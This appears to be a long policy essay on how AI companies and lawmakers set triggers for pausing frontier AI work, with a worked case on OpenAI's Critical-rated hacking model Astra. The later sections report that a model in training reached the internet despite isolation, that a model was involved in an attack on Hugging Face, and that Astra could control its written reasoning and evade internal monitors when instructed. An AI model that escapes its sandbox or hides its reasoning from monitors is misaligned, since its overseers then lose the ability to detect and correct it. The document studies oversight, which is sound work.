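A planner whose safeguard will be late can speed up the engineers, or slow or halt the column. After a halt, somebody has to decide when to move again. The exit cell should therefore list what must be true before the column resumes, who checks it, and who gives the order. The plan should name someone other than the person who called the halt to give that order, since the person who called it may be under the most pressure to end it.

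Planners would also prepare sequels for each way the halt might turn out. The company's safeguards might work, be only partly ready, or fail, and a rival might overtake it in the meantime. If the plan covers only the case where the safeguards work, the company will have to improvise its response to the other outcomes under pressure, which the plan was supposed to prevent.

The condition for ending a pause is easiest to write when an if-then commitment triggers the pause, because the commitment already specifies the missing safeguard and the company resumes when it is in place. A company that pauses at its own discretion has no such condition already written. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but the sentence sets no terms for resuming.

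### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, would start in January instead of November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had raised the safety and security standard it required before training, and was using the extra time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values.

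Anthropic had assigned people and equipment to the work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported for Fortune that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. It had set up highly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that number is hard to use as a measure of readiness because nobody knows how many issues remain.

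Anthropic has a review date in January, but the published condition for going ahead is loose. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei saying the wait will continue if Anthropic is "not satisfied" with its progress. The press accounts include no score, test or list of controls that would determine whether it goes ahead. Anthropic may well have such a list internally, since it says it raised its standard, but outsiders can't judge whether the company has met a standard they can't see. Mowshowitz had made the same complaint about the policy as a whole, that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

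Filled in from those accounts, the sequels look like this:

| What Anthropic finds in January | Announced next step |
|---|---|
| It is satisfied with its progress | Implied: pretraining starts |
| It is not satisfied | Stated: a longer delay, of no stated length |
| Security is ready but alignment work isn't | Blank |
| A rival has released a much stronger model | Blank |

Amodei only implies who would decide to resume, because he speaks of what "we" will do. As chief executive, he is the person most likely to make that decision.

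Anthropic could have written a measurable condition for the security half without much difficulty. For example, it could have promised to keep the new weights inside the restricted computers, and to start training only after an outside team had spent a month trying and failing to steal a dummy file of the same size. The alignment half is harder, since researchers don't agree on a test, but Anthropic could at least have said which evidence it would publish in January and who outside the company would see the rest.

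Anthropic had disclosed a delay before the November announcement. It publicly filed its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares, on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic disclosed there that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported from Reuters. It is unclear from the press accounts whether this was the same delay or an earlier one. If it was the same, investors already knew of the delay, and Amodei's essay added the January date, the aim of improving alignment and the possibility of an extension. If it was separate, Anthropic had held back its training twice in a few months.

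The prospectus also helps to show the pressure on the January decision. Anthropic warned investors that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. In the amended version of 2 November, it reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, which it will need a steady supply of competitive models to pay for. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. The delay shows it was willing to do somewhat more than that. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, which is encouraging, but one morning's trading after a six-week delay is little evidence of how shareholders would react to a six-month one.

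### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called the extra time "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days. He thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

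Two or three days is about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. The difference makes more sense given that Anthropic postponed one training run while, as UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports, research and development continued on a smaller scale. Researchers can keep finding better methods to use in the delayed run, so the finished model may recover much of the lost time. Lifland's group expected a greater effect from the separate 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve its successors, provided the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid automation.

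The estimate comes from a model of how AI research speeds up, and nobody can yet check such a model against real events. Lifland says his group's figures for the waiting periods are medians of wide, highly uncertain distributions, and the figure for the training delay deserves at least as much caution. The group also favours the much stronger measure of pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate, so it has a reason to find small delays inadequate. But it supported the waiting periods and several of Amodei's other proposals, and it criticised the training delay only mildly.

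The two assessments also measure different effects of the delay. Amodei was describing how much it sets Anthropic back against its rivals, and Lifland was describing how it changes when dangerous AI arrives. Neither figure measures how much better Anthropic will guard the weights when training starts, which was the main reason for the delay. Six weeks could be enough to finish restricted computers that were already under construction. It is much less likely to be enough for the wider security programme, which Anthropic had scheduled for July 2027, or for the alignment problem, which Lifland's group doesn't expect anyone to solve with high confidence in the next year or two.

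## Triggers in law and in proposals for law

In all the commitments described so far, the company wrote the rule, judged whether its own model had met the trigger, and chose when to change the rule. A law can give any of these jobs to someone outside the company. In the river-crossing plan, the division above the brigade might order it to stay on the near bank until division headquarters has read the patrol's report. It might instead order the brigade to write a crossing plan and send in a copy. The brigade must obey either order, but the second leaves the decision to cross with the brigade's commander.

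Three cells of the decision-point table show what kind of order a law gives. They record who writes the trigger, who declares that a model has met it, and whether an official can stop the model.

### Laws already passed

| Law | Who writes the trigger | Who declares it met | Can an official stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Lawmakers, for computing power; the company, for dangerous capabilities | The company, though officials can decide that the law covers a model | Yes |
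| California's SB 53 | Lawmakers, for computing power and revenue; the company, for dangerous capabilities | The company | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | The company | No |

Lawmakers have written the triggers that are easy to measure and left the harder ones to the companies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The company has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The number of operations is easy to observe but only loosely related to danger, since better training methods produce more capable models from the same number.

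Under the Safety and Security chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, which covers dangerous capabilities, signatories write a framework that sorts risks into tiers and sets safeguards for each. Before releasing a model, they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold the model back if it isn't. This closely resembles the Seoul pledge, except that the Commission can now act on what it reads. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Companies don't need its permission to release a model, so it will often be acting on one that people already use.

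California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, gives officials much less to do. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publish a framework, post a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Developers must also be more open about how they define and assess their thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but they still choose the thresholds themselves. California can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks the law, for instance by not following its own published framework, but it can't order the company to hold back a model.

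This was deliberate. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly called its successor, SB 53, "very light-touch" and much narrower. SB 53 does handle amendments better, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law allows changes like Meta's replacement of "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" in April 2026, if the company publishes its reasons.

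New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published frameworks and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also added a frontier AI law, SB 315, so a company may have to check one commitment against three state laws as well as the European one.

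Companies have responded by keeping two documents. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, which it said could go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI has a similar pair. Mowshowitz remarked that Anthropic had shown it would submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real". Mowshowitz is right that there are two, but Anthropic was open about this, and having both doesn't show that either is insincere. It does affect enforcement, because California can only hold a company to the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic's promise to delay is in the voluntary policy, so the state could enforce it only if the compliance framework contains the same promise.

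The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has even less legal force. It is voluntary, so no official can use it to stop a model. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These help a company notice a problem and decide what to do, but the trigger has to be set elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the signatories had agreed to establish safety standards, and he offered his company's later proposal for common limits as a way to do that.

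### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules for frontier AI that differed on whether anyone outside the company could stop a model. OpenAI wanted evaluators who could not block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing like the US aviation regulator's, with a government able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's document, pointed out that policymakers would still have to build most of what OpenAI's scheme depended on, including its threshold definitions.

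Anthropic's version was fairly specific about the observer. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, reports that a company would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from seeking out the most lenient evaluator.

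Amodei went further on 30 November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's delay to its next training run. He outlined five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, must test frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
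3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Companies can't train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The last principle is an if-then commitment that a government would enforce. If Congress passed it, the commitment would no longer depend on Anthropic staying ahead, because the same rule would bind its American rivals. It would not bind companies outside the United States, so the argument about rivals would then be about China.

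The wording needs a lot of work before anyone could apply it. "Certain capability thresholds" does not specify the trigger, and "corresponding" leaves the exit condition to whoever judges the match. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all revised their own documents since 2025, so an agency that took its thresholds from one of them would be adopting rules that the companies keep changing. Congress might do better to name the kinds of danger and require the agency to publish the thresholds, along with the test scores that count as ruling them out, before a model's tests begin.

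Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. This is hard to reconcile with the June framework, which accepted overriding state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Because Amodei has offered principles but no bill, Bullock suggested writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports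 it.

### What a waiting period does

The waiting period is the most concrete of Amodei's proposals. It responds to his worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then do the same faster. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety research.

As an invented example, suppose that each new generation of model takes six months of work at today's speed, and that each generation doubles the speed of research once the company uses it. With no wait, the company finishes successive generations in 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. Now suppose it must wait two months before using each new model for research. When the first new model is ready, the company works at the old speed for two months and completes a third of the next generation. It then switches to the new model and finishes the rest in two more months.

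| Generation | Months with no wait | Months with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total | 11.25 | 14 |

Three two-month waits cause a total delay of less than three months, because research continues with the previous model during each wait. But the fourth generation takes twice as long as it otherwise would. The wait acts as a control rod in the sense that it slows progress more as progress speeds up.

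More careful models give results of a similar size. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They compared this with Amodei's hope, in his September essay, that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

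The two sets of estimates come from the same family of models, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also assumes, generously by his own account, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's text applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a string of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them qualified. A rule that compared each new model with the best one that had already completed its waiting period would close this gap, because small improvements would add up until they triggered the wait.

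Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. Some critics consider even the longer wait far too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near a precipice, where slowing down a little doesn't help and the driver has to stop. He assumes, optimistically, that runaway progress would begin six Claude generations before the dangerous point. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay, and less if research continues in the meantime.

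An outsider also couldn't easily tell whether a company had kept to the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's version, points out that the company decides what counts as exempt safety work. The line between safety work and capability work is blurred, since a better method for checking a model's reasoning might also make the next model more capable. A legal waiting period would have to draw the same line, and would need an inspector with access to the company's computer logs to see which model did which work.

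### OpenAI's thresholds and perplexity

On the day Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports its two principles. The first is to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

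Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed a way to measure some of those thresholds. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that modern AI mostly draws on one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, so a measure of how well it predicts should track progress better than a collection of separate tests.

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a text that it hasn't seen, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the one that actually came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. The average loss over the whole text is the log-perplexity:

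log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 1 to the correct tokens in a four-token text, the average loss is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

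Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the values OpenAI published. The third column assumes natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
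| Next range | 0.68 to 0.7 | about 2 | More, of unknown kinds |

One advantage of using this score as a trigger is that a company can measure it during training, long before it could run a trial with novices in a laboratory. Someone at METR, speaking personally, thought it a much better trigger than computing power, because much of the gain in capability comes from using computers more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural metric to create limits around.

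The number doesn't indicate what a model can do. OpenAI says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. It doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and says it may not be testing for them. A limit there would be like an order to halt at a line on the map because previous lines had turned out to be important. That order can still be sensible if the ground ahead is unknown, though the staff can't say what danger the halt avoids.

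Perplexity also leaves out progress made after the long first stage of training. In a largely favourable post, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason at length. OpenAI began treating its models as High in biology during those years, and a trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed that change. The score has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now than it was in 2025.

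### Comparing one company's score with another's

A shared limit has to mean the same thing at each company, and at present it wouldn't, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.8 per token, while one that splits it into 80 longer tokens scores 1.0 and looks much weaker. Averaging over characters would fix this particular problem. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

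The choice of text causes more difficulty. A score depends on the mix of text, since computer code is often easier to predict than conversation, and companies train on different mixes. A company could also stay above a limit by picking text that was hard to predict, if it chose its own test text. Microsoft's AI chief said that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The measurement also has weaknesses within OpenAI, which admits that it holds back only a small amount of data for testing. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the company's curve might be an artefact of the measurement.

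Mowshowitz suggests starting by comparing each company only with itself, since the trend in a company's own scores is the most important thing to see at first. That would be enough for an early warning, but a legal limit would require someone outside all the companies to measure each of them on the same secret text.

OpenAI leaves most of the other cells empty. Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He does not specify a first limit or a date. Altman called OpenAI's principles "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

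| Cell | Amodei: thresholds | Amodei: waiting period | OpenAI: successive thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Stated: the government | Stated: Congress sets it, an agency can extend it | Blank |
| Trigger | Blank: "certain capability thresholds" | Stated loosely: significantly greater capabilities | Implied: perplexity and other measures, with no numbers |
| Branch | Stated: no training or deployment | Stated: no use in research on future capabilities | Stated: no progress past the limit |
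| Exit condition | Implied: matching improvements in safety and security | Stated: the days have passed | Implied: better monitoring, to be defined |

### Caps on research computing

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, supports the waiting period but thinks relying on blocking models one at a time is a mistake. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, examines a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver can see the edge, the brakes may be slower than expected.

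He also thinks nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore be making contested judgements while the companies pressed them to approve. He expects the auditors to give way, so that companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". He argues that a promise to stop later does little to persuade rivals, whereas a company that slows down now has already given something up.

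Westover's objection that blocking deployments ignores the danger of theft applies less to Amodei's version, which would also let the government block training and makes security part of the condition. The point about braking distance still holds, because an agency would need the same kind of safety margin as a company testing its own models, and Amodei's thresholds don't yet include numbers from which a margin could be set.

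The group would rather limit what goes into AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job on its computers, classify it by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish each category's share of computing for an independent auditor to verify. In their illustration, 64 per cent of a company's computing goes to capabilities research. A rule would cap that share, and companies would use the freed machines for customers or safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the runaway stage of AI progress by a year. They think this would probably still not be enough, so governments should use the year to arrange something more durable.

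A cap has no trigger. It is like a division ordering the column to drive more slowly, whatever the patrol reports. Nobody has to judge whether a model is dangerous, which removes the main source of delay and argument. But someone still has to judge whether a job counts as capabilities research, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define that term precisely. They also aren't very confident in any single detail of their proposal. Their logging system would be useful to Amodei too, because an inspector could use the same records to check a waiting period.

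The same group has made the best case for judging models by risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that a well-run risk-based system would be ideal. It would reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient methods and let them advance when there was strong evidence of safety, whereas a cap treats careful and careless companies alike. The group still prefers the cap because risk assessment is subjective, which makes a risk-based system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

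### Bans, and the regulator's discretion

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. The permanent ban would be difficult to trigger because someone would have to decide when a system had surpassed people, and by then the system would exist. Most of the protection would therefore come from the pause, which avoids this problem. Congress would control when the pause ended, and could leave it in place for years or end it with a weak law.

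Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland's group, which wants a pause, is less hopeful about safety. It thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China.

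The worry about China may be weaker than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. If American companies held new models back, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. With limits on computing, the United States would lose much of its lead but probably not all of it. This supports a domestic speed limit better than a long pause, which would outlast a lead of about a year.

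Amodei's most hostile critics fear the regulator more than the rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that the regulator would be the plan's "single point of failure". He complained that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but never mentioned aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that regulating companies rich enough to hire many lawyers would let the established ones write the rules and shut others out. Westover also worries that regulators might favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

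Amodei answers that blocking decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Anthropic's June *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise pairs the power to block with a warning against heavy-handed regulation. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

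## A worked case: OpenAI's critical cyber threshold in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra, a model it had rated Critical for hacking, the highest rating in its framework. No official had ordered the company to test the model or to hold parts of it back while engineers worked on the safeguards. The case therefore shows what a voluntary commitment can do when the time comes to decide.

### What OpenAI had promised

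OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the version then in force, set two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many heavily protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

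OpenAI required three main protections for a High model: strong security around the model, safeguards against misuse before public release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, its one instruction was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. In a military plan, this would be an order to stop at the decision point until someone found a way forward.

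OpenAI knew the standard was missing. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and it promised to start work on safeguards once a model looked likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It had also given safety drills a lower priority than continuous red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to test them. Red-teaming can show whether a filter holds, but it doesn't necessarily give practice to the people who must decide to stop a training run.

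### From High to Critical

Bloomberg reported that by December 2025, OpenAI was assuming its new models could be High in cyber capability. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High, as a precaution.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | 183 |
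| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said it would revise the framework | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run | 10 |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical | 4 |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | 2 |

The 183 days before the warning were OpenAI's best chance to write the missing Critical standard, but it had still not published one when the warning came. In its 1 September post, OpenAI said it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every release since February, but it described those improvements mainly as protection against customers misusing a released model.

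Tests over a few days produced strong results, and OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical. It told the public the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company deserves credit for this quick warning, because its framework sets no deadline for getting test results to the people who decide.

OpenAI spent the next 25 days gathering evidence. Astra had a perfect score on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

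This evidence doesn't quite match the definition, which requires "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI may have had more evidence that it didn't publish, or it may have judged that a model this capable would meet the rest of the definition. Either way, it applied the rating, though a company reluctant to declare the trigger met could have used the strict wording to avoid it.

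The two days between the rating and the release are harder to interpret. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in the same post in which it said that the safeguards were good enough for release. By then it had restarted its largest training run. The formal finding delayed almost nothing, because OpenAI had taken its precautions while a Critical rating was still only a possibility. In a military plan, this would be like confirming the guns on the ridge when the brigade was already crossing the ford.

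### The commitment in the decision-point table

| Cell | What OpenAI wrote in April 2025 | What it did in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Stated: do we continue development? | Asked which parts of development could continue |
| Owner | Stated: the chief executive or a person the chief executive names, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Wrote only that "we" had decided |
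| Trigger | Stated | Treated it as possibly met on 7 August and found it met by 1 September |
| Observer | Stated: OpenAI's staff, with outside testers if OpenAI thinks they are warranted | Used its own tests and expert assessors, and said it would bring in government agencies and safety organisations |
| Timing | Blank for how fast results must travel | Went from tests to a public warning within days |
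| Branch | Stated: halt | Paused the work that didn't meet new controls and held back the largest run |
| Exit condition | Stated: OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. Blank on who checks it | Resumed each kind of work once it met the new requirements, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| Amendment rule | Stated: the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes and Leadership decides | Announced a revision during the event |

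The main dispute is over the branch row. OpenAI had promised to halt, and on 7 August it halted only some of the work. On a lenient reading, it kept its promise, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model is Critical, and OpenAI had new requirements in place by the time it made that finding. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had written the standard, because it couldn't rule out Critical. The framework gives the strict reading some support, since OpenAI said there that models forecast to reach Critical needed extra safeguards during development. But OpenAI used the word "halt" only for the threshold, and didn't specify whether "further development" meant the model in question or everything the company was training.

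A full halt might also have been worse for safety. Some of the work on Astra was testing the model and its protections, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new secure environments first. A sensible plan would have exempted that work in advance. Without an exemption, OpenAI had to decide during the event which activities counted, with its next product at stake.

The owner row also raises the question of who must answer for a decision. In the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had to choose how to supervise an untested model and how quickly to resume work after partial repairs. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, argues that the company's nonprofit parent must answer for those choices because OpenAI made commitments on such decisions to state Attorneys General when it restructured. OpenAI's framework lets its board reverse a decision,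 but OpenAI hasn't said whether the board considered doing so.

The observer row is disputed too. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, the company reorganised its observers in the month before its most important observation. The quick warning in August suggests that someone was still assessing the risks.

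### What was ready and what OpenAI built during the event

In 2025 OpenAI distinguished harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model and listed examples of safeguards for each, including refusal training, access limited to trusted users, isolated computing environments, and AI monitors that watch what a model does. It organised Astra's protections along the same lines. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one in twelve, so OpenAI also relied on filters, account checks and restricted access. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

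These restrictions also affected ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and block it, even if the work was unrelated to security.

But OpenAI had written its examples for High models and warned that they were not a checklist. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its post of 18 August, it described what it had added since July:

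- stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, with network controls meant to hold even if one part of the system failed;
- monitoring of every training run and evaluation that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 7 August of all Astra's use of tools;
- a rule that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false;
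- more evidence of good behaviour throughout training, where OpenAI had previously concentrated on fewer stages.

By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had also encrypted saved copies of the model and added an alignment test that Astra had to pass before employees could use it, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

Before the summer, OpenAI had monitored some of its work, mostly its own staff's use of models and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not the model involved in the July incident. Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any plan that assigns observers according to a forecast has this weakness, because a wrong forecast also removes the observers who would have corrected it.

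OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference (running a model to produce output) being monitored. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because only some of a company's computers do monitored inference. If 30 per cent of them did (an invented figure), the monitoring would take another 6 per cent of the total. That is still a lot of expensive hardware, and a company that hadn't set it aside would have to take it from research or customers in the middle of an emergency. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

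OpenAI admitted on the day of the release that its new monitoring had a limitation. Much of the monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. This made the safeguard weaker against the model that had prompted much of it. Astra sometimes evaded the internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. Without such instructions, it was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules, and OpenAI had no sign that it was exploiting the weakness on its own.

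### Pauses that no threshold triggered

Most of OpenAI's stoppages in 2026 followed model misbehavior, such as the July attack on Hugging Face and a September case in which a model in training reached the internet when it was supposed to be cut off. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had also paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed.

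The two-week pause disclosed on 18 August belongs mainly in this group. It covered reinforcement learning, the training stage where a model learns from rewards, for models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI at first presented the pause as a response to both the July incident and the possibility that Astra was Critical. On 1 September it described the pause as following the July incident. The pause is therefore weaker evidence that the Critical threshold works than the 7 August restrictions on Astra or the extra time OpenAI held back its largest run.

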